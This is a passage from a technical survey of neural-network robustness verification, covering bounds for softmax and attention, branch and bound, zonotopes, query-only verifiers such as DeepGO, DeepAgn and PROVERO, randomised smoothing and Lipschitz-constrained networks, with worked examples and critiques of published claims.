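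The attention version of the running example needs this freedom. Write p = a₂ + w₁d, where d = a₁ − a₂. At ε = 0.5, d lies in [−1, 1] and w₁ in [0.269, 0.731]. The two lower planes for w₁d are

0.269d − w₁ + 0.269 and 0.731d + w₁ − 0.731.

Either plane alone gives a lower bound on p of at most −0.19. Averaging the two planes equally cancels w₁ and leaves 0.5d − 0.231. Since a₂ + 0.5d = x₁, this proves p ≥ x₁ − 0.231 ≥ 0.269. The resulting lower bound on the margin is −0.031, slightly too low to prove robustness.

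Huang and colleagues tested their bounds on sentiment classifiers with up to three attention layers, perturbing the embedding of one word. When they limited the change to each coordinate separately, the average certified radius of the three-layer networks rose by about 9% on restaurant and business reviews and 3% on movie reviews. A query took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the fixed planes. They did not test perturbations of more than three words, because the radii would have been too small for a useful comparison.

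They also tried curved bounds on xy, which have an average error one third smaller than the best planes. But bound propagation can use only the tangent planes of these bounds, and the tangent plane at the centre is no more accurate on average than the best planes. This version did worse than the fixed planes on the one-layer movie-review network.

Liu and colleagues tested networks with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact language model with four. In the best cases, their optimised planes gave radii 3.6 times as large as those from the fixed planes on the six-layer networks and about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT, but there was hardly any improvement on one-layer networks. The benefit plausibly grows with depth because loose bounds in one layer widen the ranges in all later ones. The classifiers other than TinyBERT used normalisation without the usual division by the standard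 deviation, which left one fewer nonlinear step to verify.

A quicker version of their method replaces optimisation with a rule for choosing between the two planes. The rule compares how far the input of the added ReLU can rise above zero with how far it can fall below. With the formulas as printed, these distances are always equal, so the comparison gives no basis for choosing either plane. The paper nevertheless reports gains of up to 1.8 times for this version, which the formulas do not explain.

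### Branch and bound for smooth functions

Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two linear cases, but a smooth function is still curved on each side of a split, so the verifier must relax both pieces again. For exp(x) on [0, 1], the chord rises at most 0.21 above the curve. After a split at 0.5, the largest errors on the two halves are 0.04 and 0.07. Further splits can make the error arbitrarily small but never zero. A search that keeps narrowing all the ranges can in principle settle any case whose smallest margin is nonzero, but no fixed number of splits is guaranteed to be enough.

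Often one split is enough. In the running example, splitting d at zero leaves the softmax nonlinear on both halves but tightens the bounds enough to prove robustness. If d lies in [0, 1], then w₁ is at least 0.5, and the first lower plane becomes w₁d ≥ 0.5d. If d lies in [−1, 0], then w₁ is at most 0.5, and the second plane gives the same inequality. In both cases p ≥ a₂ + 0.5d = x₁ ≥ 0.5, and 0.5 is the exact minimum of p.

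Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, added this kind of search to α,β-CROWN under the name GenBaB. It can split the range of any neuron that feeds a nonlinear function, including a neuron that is one factor of a product. The midpoint is often a poor place to split, so before verification GenBaB computes the splitting points that leave the smallest area between the upper and lower lines. It does this for many possible ranges and stores the results in a table. Building the table took about 12 minutes for the vision transformers, and the same table was used for every image.

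GenBaB estimates how much a split would raise the bound on the margin by updating only the functions directly after the neuron, then using the linear bounds it saved for that neuron at the start to go straight to the input. On a small CIFAR-10 network with sine activations, α,β-CROWN verified 4 of 100 difficult images without splitting. Splitting at midpoints with a version of the older BaBSR rule raised this to 9. Switching to the new estimate raised it to 56, and adding the stored splitting points raised it to 60.

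The vision transformers in the tests had one or two layers and three or six attention heads, and ε was 1/255. The team first removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those that an attack could break. These are the numbers verified:

| Layers, heads | Images | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
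| 2, 6 | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

For these small transformers, nearly all of GenBaB's improvement comes from splitting the ReLUs in the fully connected parts, which ordinary branch and bound can already do. Splitting the exponentials, products and divisions as well verifies only one or two more images per network. The headline comparison does not show this because its baseline does no splitting at all.

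### Zonotopes and larger transformers

Another line of work represents the possible values of a layer as a zonotope. Each value is a centre plus a weighted sum of shared variables that range over [−1, 1]. If x = 1 + e₁ and y = 1 − e₁, the shared variable cancels in x + y, which is always 2. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021) introduced DeepT, which extends zonotopes to perturbations measured by straight-line distance or the sum of the absolute changes. DeepT was the first tool to certify transformers on long sentences in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms.

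The paper reports average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method, but Huang and colleagues write that DeepT is faster than the 2020 verifier and does not certify more. The two claims probably concern different versions of that verifier. One version carries bounds backwards through the whole network, while the other mixes forward and backward steps, which is faster but gives looser bounds. On the vision transformers in the table above, DeepT verified at most one image per network. Those tests included only images on which plain CROWN had failed, so they are weak evidence of how DeepT performs on easier images.

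*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses zonotopes whose shared variables may also appear in products and powers. It bounds softmax using a logarithmic form similar to Wei and colleagues'. The softmax outputs all keep the same shared variables, so subtracting one output from another still accounts for the fact that when one rises, others must fall. The paper states that no sound treatment of softmax for whole sets existed before, but DeepT is an earlier one.

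*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses zonotopes, applying them to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, to check whether small perturbations can change the next token it predicts. The method compares the predicted token with its main competitors and uses a cruder bound for the rest of the 50,257-token vocabulary. At ε = 0.002, it verified that the prediction could not change in 20 of 50 samples.

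The method multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor chosen from experiments, so it does not prove robustness. With a factor of 2, the team found no wrong certificates among 450 checks on GPT-2 and a small BERT model. A factor of 1.5 would have raised the share on GPT-2 to 54%. A proof would need an error bound derived from the network's weights, and such bounds tend to grow quickly over 12 layers.

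Designers can avoid the exponentials by replacing softmax with sparsemax, which also produces weights that add up to 1 but is piecewise linear. For two scores, the first weight is (1 + s₁ − s₂)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses sparsemax to compute exact robust radii for transformers in a lane departure warning system. The products in attention remain, so the computation needs a solver that accepts quadratic constraints as well as integer variables. The transformers were not consistently more robust than ordinary fully connected networks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) also uses sparsemax, to build a GPT-style model that an SMT solver can encode. Neither result applies to existing language models, which use softmax and would need retraining.

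## Verifying a network through queries alone

Every verifier described so far reads the network's weights. Customers who pay for access to a model over the internet usually cannot do this, and neither can auditors whom the owner only allows to run the model. In this black-box setting, they submit an input, receive the logits or probabilities, and then choose the next input. A single query can confirm a counterexample and so disprove robustness, but proving robustness requires an additional assumption.

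### Why queries alone prove nothing

Suppose a verifier has queried finitely many points and is about to declare the network robust. Pick any other point z in the perturbation set, and let d be the distance from z to the nearest queried point, measured by the largest change in a coordinate. Now add this function to the logit of a rival class:

h(x) = H · ReLU(1 − maxᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢ| / d).

The function h is zero at every queried point, so the altered network has the same outputs as the original at those points. At z, h equals H, and if H is at least as large as the margin there, z is a counterexample. The verifier therefore declares both networks robust and is wrong about the altered one. Choosing each query based on earlier outputs does not help, because those outputs are identical for both networks. A verifier that queries at random may hit the spike, but narrowing the spike makes the probability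 of this arbitrarily small. Restricting the question to ReLU networks with max-pooling does not help either, since a few ReLUs and a maximum are enough to build h.

In the running example, adding 2·ReLU(1 − 1000·max(|x₁ − 0.9|, |x₂ − 0.1|)) to the logit of class B raises it to 2.3 at (0.9, 0.1), where class A has a logit of 1. This changes the network's output only inside a square with sides of 0.002 around that point. For ε = 0.5, the counterexamples fill less than two millionths of the perturbation set.

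There are finitely many possible digital images of a given size, so a verifier could in principle query the network on every allowed one. But if each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit may change by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, there are 17⁷⁸⁴ images to check, or nearly 10⁹⁶⁵.

### What a known Lipschitz constant adds

The spike works because the margin can fall arbitrarily steeply. A Lipschitz constant K for the margin rules this out:

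|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ K · maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

A query at q that returns a positive margin now proves that the margin is positive at every point closer to q than m(q)/K.

In the running example, the margin is x₁ + |x₂| − 0.3. Changing each coordinate by at most t changes the margin by at most 2t, so K = 2. One query at the centre returns 0.7, which proves robustness for every ε below 0.35, the same range that interval arithmetic proved. For ε = 0.5, the square can be divided into quarters and each quarter's centre queried. The margin is 0.7 at (0.75, ±0.25) and 1.2 at (1.25, ±0.25). Every point in a quarter is within 0.25 of its centre in each coordinate, so the margin falls by at most 0.5 and stays at or above 0.2, which is its exact minimum over the square. The same four queries, scaled to the square, prove robustness for every ε below 0.7.

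With n inputs, halving every side produces 2ⁿ boxes, which means about 10²³⁶ queries for 784 pixels. No choice of queries avoids this growth in the worst case. If every query returns the same margin M, a point at least M/K away from every queried point could still be a counterexample, because a margin that changes with slope K can fall to zero over that distance. The verifier therefore has to cover the perturbation set with boxes of half-width M/K, which takes at least (Kε/M)ⁿ boxes.

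The verifier cannot determine the constant from queries, because the spike above raises it from 2 to about 2,000 without changing any answer the verifier has seen. Someone with access to the weights has to calculate it, or the verifier has to take it on trust.

### DeepGO's search

If the margin varies, a verifier can save queries by placing them where its lower bound is weakest. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, built the tool DeepGO on this principle. For one input, each query at y gives a lower bound w(y) − K|x − y| on the function w that the tool minimises. Together these bounds form a saw-tooth under the graph. Between neighbouring queries at a and b, the lowest point of the saw-tooth is at

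x = (a + b)/2 + (w(a) − w(b))/(2K),

and its height is (w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2. DeepGO queries the network at the lowest of these points, which replaces one tooth with two shorter ones. The smallest value seen so far is an upper bound on the minimum, and the search stops when the two bounds are close enough.

The one-input network from the discussion of branch and bound shows how this works. Its margin falls from 1.6 at x = −1 to 0.1 at x = 0 and stays at 0.1 up to x = 1. Its steepest slope is 2, so K = 2:

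| Queries so far | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1.15 |
| 3 | −0.525 |
| 5 | −0.213 |
| 9 | −0.056 |
| 15 | 0.022 |

After 15 queries the bound is positive, which proves the network robust. A verifier with access to the weights needed only one split. Most of the 15 queries are in the flat stretch, where the margin is small and the search has to rule out a dip between every pair of neighbouring points.

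For several inputs, DeepGO nests these searches. The outer search varies x₁ and runs a complete search over the remaining inputs for each value it tries. The total error is only the sum of the errors at each level, but the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each search took 15 queries, eight pixels would take 15⁸, or about 2.6 billion. An adaptive version reduces the work by keeping all the inner searches open and always continuing the most promising one.

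DeepGO accepts any layer with a Lipschitz constant, because the constants of successive layers multiply to give one for the whole network. ReLU has constant 1. So does max-pooling, since the largest of several numbers cannot change by more than the number that changes most. For softmax, if no logit changes by more than t, no probability changes by more than t/2. (The constant that Ruan and colleagues print for softmax contains the layer's inputs where the derivative contains its outputs. For two logits near zero it is close to zero, although the true slope is ¼, so a tool that used the printed formula could declare a fragile network safe.)

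The product is valid but often far too large, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of 1,024, so a margin of 0.7 certifies a radius of only 0.0007 per query. Training networks to have a small constant makes such certificates much more useful.

Ruan and colleagues describe their problem as NP-complete in the number of inputs that change, rather than in the number of hidden neurons. Extra neurons make each query slower, but they add queries only if they raise K. The published proof needs repair. To show that the problem is in NP, Ruan and colleagues guess which inputs must change and in what order, and then optimise them one at a time. This can miss the minimum. For example, the function 2|x₁ − x₂| − x₁ is 0 at (0, 0), and no change to a single coordinate within the unit square makes it smaller, yet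 it is −1 at (1, 1). A simpler argument that works is to guess the whole input to enough digits and run the network on it.

The experiments fit this account of the running time. On six networks with two inputs, DeepGO took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds. For a layer of 1,000 neurons it took 1.8 seconds, while SHERLOCK, a tool based on MILP, took almost eight minutes. Reluplex timed out on four of the six networks. The results for SHERLOCK and Reluplex come from an earlier paper, which used a more powerful machine. However, two inputs are close to the best case for DeepGO.

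The team also tested seven convolutional networks, with 5 to 19 layers, on MNIST digits reduced to 14×14 pixels. They chose groups of eight pixels, let each pixel in a group take any value from black to white, and kept the other 188 fixed. For one image of a 0, the lowest confidence the network could reach was 74.36%, down from 99.95%, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. This is well above 50%, so the predicted class could not change. For an image of a 9, one network's confidence stayed above 94%, while another's could drop to 1.8%. These results cover much larger changes than the usual perturbation set, but in only 4% of the pixels.

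### When the constant is only an estimate

A smaller K makes the search faster, so Ruan and colleagues offer a shortcut that replaces the calculated constant with an estimate from the queries:

K = η · max |w(yⱼ) − w(yⱼ₋₁)| / |yⱼ − yⱼ₋₁|, with η > 1.

The estimate is the steepest slope between neighbouring queries, increased by a safety factor. In *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) based a new tool, DeepAgn, on this estimate. DeepAgn needs only the network's outputs. They call its guarantee provable on the grounds that the bounds converge to the true minimum.

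In the running example, the search can stop with a wrong lower bound before the estimates of the constant converge. At ε = 0.8, one edge of the square has x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ running from −0.8 to 0.8, and the margin along it is |x₂| − 0.1. A search that starts with the two ends finds a margin of 0.7 at both. The slope between them is zero, so the estimated constant is zero and the lower bound is 0.7. This equals the upper bound, so the search stops. The true constant along the edge is 1. With that value, the saw-tooth would have had its lowest point at x₂ = 0, and the third query would have found the counterexample (0.2, 0).

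Starting with more points would avoid this failure, but a narrower dip would cause it again. According to the convergence argument, the sampled slopes approach the steepest true slope as the queries fill the interval. But the queries fill the interval only if the search continues, and an estimate that is too low can end it early. After finitely many steps, DeepAgn has shown that the network is robust if K is large enough, and no number of queries can confirm that K is large enough.

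DeepAgn failed in this way in Zhang and colleagues' experiments when K was fixed at 0.1, returning a false safe radius. All the values they tried from 1 upwards gave the correct radius, but larger values took more iterations. The running time also grew exponentially with the number of pixels that could change.

DeepAgn can analyse a wide range of networks, including recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, and hybrids that no other tool could analyse at the time. For a network that recognises spoken commands, it computed a safe radius of 0.1591 when 7 of the 8,000 values in a recording could change. It also analysed a network that reads text in images using both convolutional and recurrent layers, allowing six pixels to vary.

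On one recurrent MNIST network, the average radius was 0.52 for DeepAgn and 0.02 for POPQORN, which uses the network's weights. The smallest successful attack averaged 0.84. The comparison probably favors DeepAgn, because POPQORN bounds changes to whole frames of the input, while DeepAgn's runs of a few minutes can only have varied a few pixels, since computation grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

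### Searching a grid as a game

Another approach restricts the search to a grid of inputs, as DLV did. This search is sound when combined with a Lipschitz constant K. If the grid has spacing τ, every point of the perturbation set is within τ/2 of a grid point, so a margin above Kτ/2 at all the grid points proves robustness throughout the set. In the running example at ε = 0.5, the smallest margin on a grid with spacing 0.1 is 0.2, which exceeds Kτ/2 = 0.1, so 121 queries prove robustness.

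DeepGame, a 2020 tool that Zhang and colleagues include in their comparison, treats the search through such a grid as a game. One player picks part of the image and the other chooses how to change the pixels there. If the players cooperate, their best strategy leads to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. Monte Carlo tree search plays many partly random games and gradually favours the moves that worked best. Any adversarial example it finds gives an upper limit on the robust radius.

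A lower limit is harder to obtain because it requires ruling out every grid point within that distance. The number of these points grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and sampling the game tree leaves most of them unvisited. The game helps order the search, but the proof still depends on the Lipschitz constant and on covering the grid.

### Bounding the share of counterexamples

Random sampling supports a weaker conclusion but requires no assumptions about the network. If a share s of the perturbation set consists of counterexamples, N inputs drawn independently at random from the set all miss them with probability (1 − s)ᴺ. For s = 0.001 and N = 4,603, this probability is 1%. If all 4,603 inputs keep the original class, we can therefore be 99% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the inputs in the set are counterexamples. The calculation does not depend on the number of pixels or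 neurons.

In the running example at ε = 0.8, counterexamples fill 0.39% of the square, so a sample of this size would contain about 18. At ε = 0.71, just beyond the true radius, they fill 0.005%, and a sample of the same size would miss them all about 80% of the time.

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, developed the tool PROVERO for questions of this kind. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. PROVERO should answer "yes" if the share of counterexamples is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η, with an error probability of at most δ in each case. The guarantee does not cover shares between these two values. The team calls this guarantee sound, but counterexamples can exist even when "yes" is correct, so PROVERO is not a sound robustness verifier in the usual sense.

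The obvious method is to estimate the share to within η/2, which takes 12·ln(1/δ)/η² samples. For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is about 55 million samples, or more than 1,000 hours at 0.07 seconds per query. PROVERO saves samples by running easier tests first. Suppose θ is 0.1 and the true share is 0.3. Distinguishing a share below 0.15 from one above 0.25 takes fewer than 900 samples, and the result already shows that the share exceeds 0.1. If the first tests are inconclusive, PROVERO halves the intervals around θ and tries again. It divides δ among all the tests it might run, so the total probability of an error is at most δ. In this example it needs 4,246 samples in total.

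PROVERO ran on five networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, each with 15 to 50 million hidden units. It returned a result within 2,000 seconds for more than 98% of the inputs, while ERAN, which uses the networks' weights, timed out on all five. But this was a very mild test of robustness because the perturbations were tiny. The largest had a Euclidean length of 14/255, and a random perturbation of that length is spread over about 150,000 pixel values. If these values run from 0 to 1, a typical one changes by less than a twentieth of one brightness level.

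### How a tiny share can hide an adversarial example

An attacker can choose small changes to many pixels so that their effects add up, as in the earlier example of a neuron with 784 inputs, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. Suppose the margin is a similar weighted sum, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and equals 1 at the original image. An attacker then needs only ε = 0.013 to reduce it to zero.

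If ε is 0.05, almost four times as large, and the changes are chosen at random, the margin varies with a standard deviation of only 0.08. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, the chance that the margin falls by 1 is less than one in 100 billion. PROVERO would report a negligible share of counterexamples, even though an attacker would find one immediately.

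Baluta and colleagues used PROVERO to measure what they call adversarial hardness, the largest perturbation size for which the share of counterexamples stays below about 0.1%. Across their networks, its average correlation with the smallest perturbation found by PGD was 0.86. They propose using it to compare networks without depending on a particular attack. In the weighted-sum example, hardness is about 0.2, which is 16 times the attacker's 0.013, but doubling the margin would double both, which may explain why the two measures are correlated. A high correlation therefore means that hardness can be used to rank networks or images, but not to estimate how far away the nearest adversarial example is.

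The share of counterexamples is the right quantity to measure for some purposes. Randomised smoothing, for instance, classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies, so its result depends on how many copies the network misclassifies.

Estimating the share of counterexamples precisely enough to tell a tiny value from zero is hard. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) proved that, for binarised networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1, counting the inputs with a given property is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Even an estimate correct to within a fixed factor would have to distinguish no counterexamples from one, so no efficient method, including random sampling, can provide such estimates in general unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.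 PROVERO avoids this obstacle because it allows a fixed absolute error, so it can treat one counterexample as none.

The team's tool, NPAQ, is designed to give estimates that are correct to within a chosen factor, but it needs the network's weights. It translates the network into a logical formula and uses a SAT solver to estimate the number of solutions. It solved 97% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each, for networks with at most about 51,000 parameters.

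### Scenario and conformal methods

Scenario methods also draw random inputs, but they bound the margin instead of counting errors. If the smallest margin among 4,603 samples is m, the same calculation as before gives 99% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of inputs have a margin below m. When m is well above zero, this is more informative than a count of zero errors, but it doesn't limit how small the margin could be on the remaining inputs.

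Conformal methods use a symmetry argument. If 999 sampled inputs and one new input come independently from the same distribution, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to have the smallest margin. The probability that the new input has a margin below all the others is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. This probability averages over the choice of samples, whereas the scenario statement attaches a confidence level to the particular samples drawn. Both guarantees apply only to inputs drawn at random from the distribution, not to inputs an attacker chooses deliberately.

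Two tools from the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, include conformal methods alongside exact ones. NNV's developers say that conformal methods scale better to large networks and inputs but give only probabilistic guarantees. The competition's scoring has no category for such guarantees, so an "unsat" result based on samples earns the same 10 points as a proof unless another tool produces a counterexample.

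### SobolBox in the 2026 competition

SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, entered the competition as a purely black-box tool. It uses a Sobol sequence to spread its first queries evenly over the perturbation set, then runs optimisers from the inputs that gave the most extreme outputs. If it finds a violation, it returns the counterexample. Otherwise, it returns "unsat" if no value between the smallest and largest outputs it found would violate the property.

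Unlike a relaxation, this range contains only outputs that the search has found, so the true range may be wider. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the tool's own description of these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

On cGAN, a benchmark of networks that generate images, SobolBox received two penalties. Its 9 proofs and 10 counterexamples were worth 190 points, but the penalties totaled 300, so its score for the benchmark was zero. Both penalties were probably for false claims of safety, because the two best tools each found 12 counterexamples among the 21 problems, two more than SobolBox. Those tools proved only eight properties, so SobolBox's ninth "proof", which earned points because nobody refuted it, probably concerns a problem that neither of them settled. SobolBox missed a violation even though the search space was small, with only five inputs that can vary.

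SobolBox solved every problem on two other benchmarks, which had two and four varying inputs. On ACAS Xu, which has five, it solved 157 of 186 problems without a penalty. It missed many counterexamples on problems with more inputs. On a sentence-classification benchmark with 30 inputs, it found 203, while the leading tools found 662. Across the main track, apparently only 2 of its 206 "unsat" answers were wrong. That is a good record for a search, but a user who gets a single "unsat" cannot tell whether it is correct.

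### Proving robustness without revealing the weights

An owner who wants to keep the weights secret could still offer more than query access, such as a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic proof that a computation on secret numbers had a certain result, and it reveals nothing else about those numbers. In principle, the owner could publish a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. The owner could then run bound propagation and prove in zero knowledge that the lower bound on the margin is positive. The customer would get a guarantee for every input in the perturbation set, and the impossibility argument would not apply, because the proof depends on the weights.

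The simplest bounds suit this kind of proof best. Proving the result of interval arithmetic should take roughly as much work as proving two ordinary predictions. With branch and bound, the owner could leave out the search and prove only that the bounds for the final cases are correct and that these cases cover the whole perturbation set. A hard problem could still have many thousands of cases. The customer would also need a proof with each prediction that the service used the committed network.

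## Other ways to certify robustness

Solvers and branch-and-bound methods verify a network exactly as its owner trained it, but they can take exponential time. Four other approaches reduce this time in different ways. Set propagation is the closest to the methods described so far because it certifies the same network. Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier built from the network, while Lipschitz-constrained networks and certified training require the owner to design or train the network with certification in mind.

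### Zonotopes and star sets

Set propagation pushes the whole perturbation set forward through the layers and checks whether the resulting outputs include a wrong class. A zonotope, the representation that DeepT uses, describes this set by a centre and weighted variables in [−1, 1]. An affine layer turns one zonotope into another without any error, because it only changes the centre and the weights. An unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u] needs an approximation and a new variable e:

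a = λz + μ + μe, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2.

This places the output between two parallel lines, λz and λ(z − l), the same lines that Fast-Lin uses. They enclose twice the area of the triangle relaxation.

In the running example at ε = 0.5, the inputs are x₁ = 1 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5e₂. Both ReLUs are always active, so

a₁ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and a₂ = 1 + 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂.

The pooled value is p = a₁ + ReLU(a₂ − a₁), and the difference a₂ − a₁ = −e₂ lies in [−1, 1]. The formula gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, so the ReLU becomes −0.5e₂ + 0.25 + 0.25e₃. Adding a₁ cancels e₂:

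p = 1.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃.

The smallest value of this expression is 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.2, which is its exact minimum. Zonotopes are usually less precise. Li and colleagues rank them as tighter than intervals but looser than general linear bounds when all the methods start from the same neuron ranges.

A star set also has a centre and weighted variables, but the variables must satisfy linear constraints. These constraints allow exact case splits. In the example, the two cases of the max-pool become one star with e₂ ≥ 0 and another with e₂ ≤ 0. An exact star-set verifier is complete for networks with ReLU and max-pooling, but the number of stars can double at each unstable ReLU and quadruple at each 2×2 pool. An approximate verifier keeps a single star and adds a new variable for each uncertain output, with constraints such as those of the triangle. It must then solve linear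 programs to find a neuron's range, whereas with a zonotope the verifier only adds up the absolute values of the weights.

Among the tools that work this way, CORA relies mainly on zonotopes, and PyRAT combines them with intervals. NNV and nnenum use star sets, and nnenum applies quick approximations before splitting them. CORA and NNV also analyse control systems, in which a network's output influences its next input, so the user needs the whole set of possible outputs rather than just the sign of one margin. All four tools can remove a final softmax, as other verifiers do, but they must approximate a softmax inside the network.

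### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common class. The robustness guarantee applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

To derive the certified radius, let p be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy of x to class A. Moving x by a vector δ moves the centre of the noise, which changes this probability. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the probability falls furthest if the boundary of class A is a flat surface perpendicular to δ. Only the component of the noise along δ then matters. Call it t. Class A covers the region t ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the move, the probability of class A is

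Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

where |δ| is the Euclidean length of δ. This is above one half, so class A still wins the vote, as long as |δ| is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, derive the same radius from a Lipschitz bound. For any network, Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability has Lipschitz constant 1/σ as a function of the input. If the runner-up's probability q is also known, the radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))/2, which is larger whenever q is below 1 − p.

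For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. The radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, and if each changes by ε, the length is ε√3072, or about 55ε. The certificate therefore guarantees robustness only for ε up to 0.0058, or about 1.5/255. For a 224×224 colour image, the same radius guarantees robustness only to changes of up to about 0.2/255 per value.

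The running example shows how much the vote can change a classifier. With σ = 0.25, the network assigns a noisy copy of (1, 0) to class B only if x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at most 0.3, which has a probability of about 0.0006. The smoothed classifier's certified radius is therefore 0.81, while the network's own Euclidean radius is 0.7, because (0.3, 0) is a counterexample. At (0.25, 0) the network predicts class B, but 69% of the noisy copies fall in class A, so the smoothed classifier predicts class A.

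In practice, the user doesn't know p exactly, so they estimate it from samples and put a lower confidence limit into the formula. If the network assigns 9,000 of 10,000 copies to class A, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.89, and the radius for σ = 0.25 shrinks from 0.32 to 0.31. If it assigns all 10,000 to class A, the limit is 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, all assigned to class A, the radius is 3.8σ. For σ = 0.25, the certified radius therefore cannot exceed 0.80 with 10,000 copies or 0.95 with 100,000, however robust the network is.

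*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports results that show the ceiling. On MNIST with σ = 0.25, standard smoothing certified 93.8% of test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.25, 69.0% at 0.75, and none at 1. A training method that rewards consistent predictions under noise raised the share at 0.75 to 96.0%, but the share at 1 was still zero. More noise raises the ceiling but makes the images harder to classify.

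Smoothing needs only the predicted class of each noisy copy of the input, so the same proof applies whether or not the network contains max-pooling, softmax or attention. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies it on ImageNet to BEiT, a large pre-trained image transformer, after a diffusion model has removed noise from each copy. Bound propagation has certified only much smaller vision transformers. However, each smoothing certificate requires many queries to the network. The experiments in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) used up to 100,000 samples on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a GPU, and 10,000 on a Raspberry Pi 4. The deployed system also has to take a vote over noisy copies for every ordinary prediction, because the guarantee does not cover a single run of the network.

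### Networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant

DeepGO needed many queries to cover a perturbation set because the Lipschitz constants of ordinary networks are large. If the designer keeps the constant small, a single forward pass can certify a useful radius. Suppose the vector of logits has Lipschitz constant L, with Euclidean distance for both inputs and logits. Two logits can move in opposite directions, so their difference changes by at most √2·L per unit of distance. Brau and colleagues give the resulting certified radius for a margin m as

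R = m/(√2·L).

If both distances are instead the largest change in a coordinate, the radius is m/(2L).

In the running example, the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which stretches every Euclidean distance by √2. ReLU and max-pooling never increase a distance here, so L = √2, and the margin of 0.7 gives a radius of 0.35. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses a separate constant for each pair of logits. Since class B's logit never changes, this constant is only √2, and the radius rises to 0.49, still below the true radius of 0.7. Tobler and colleagues also found that an earlier certifier could compute the constants wrongly and approve inputs that were not robust.

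Most Lipschitz-constrained networks aim for L = 1 by giving every layer a constant of 1. For an affine layer, the usual choice is an orthogonal weight matrix, which preserves all distances. A matrix that shrinks distances would also keep L at or below 1, but it would tend to shrink the margins too. A training penalty can encourage orthogonality but achieves it only approximately. Alternatively, the designer can use a formula that converts unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix, or restrict the optimiser to orthogonal matrices.

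Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) took the last approach in *LipNeXt* and trained networks with up to two billion parameters. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image, apart from a possible change of sign, so their network uses shifts combined with orthogonal matrices in place of ordinary convolutions. The activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.

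Max-pooling over non-overlapping squares has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the Euclidean norm, so LipNeXt could use it, but its final pooling layer instead takes the square root of the sum of squares over each channel. The certificate is computed from the logits, so the final softmax does not affect it. Standard attention is an obstacle because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so its output can change arbitrarily fast when inputs are unbounded. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

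These results are for the larger LipNeXt networks, and all radii are Euclidean. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the method proves robustness at the stated radius.

| Dataset | Euclidean radius | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
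| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

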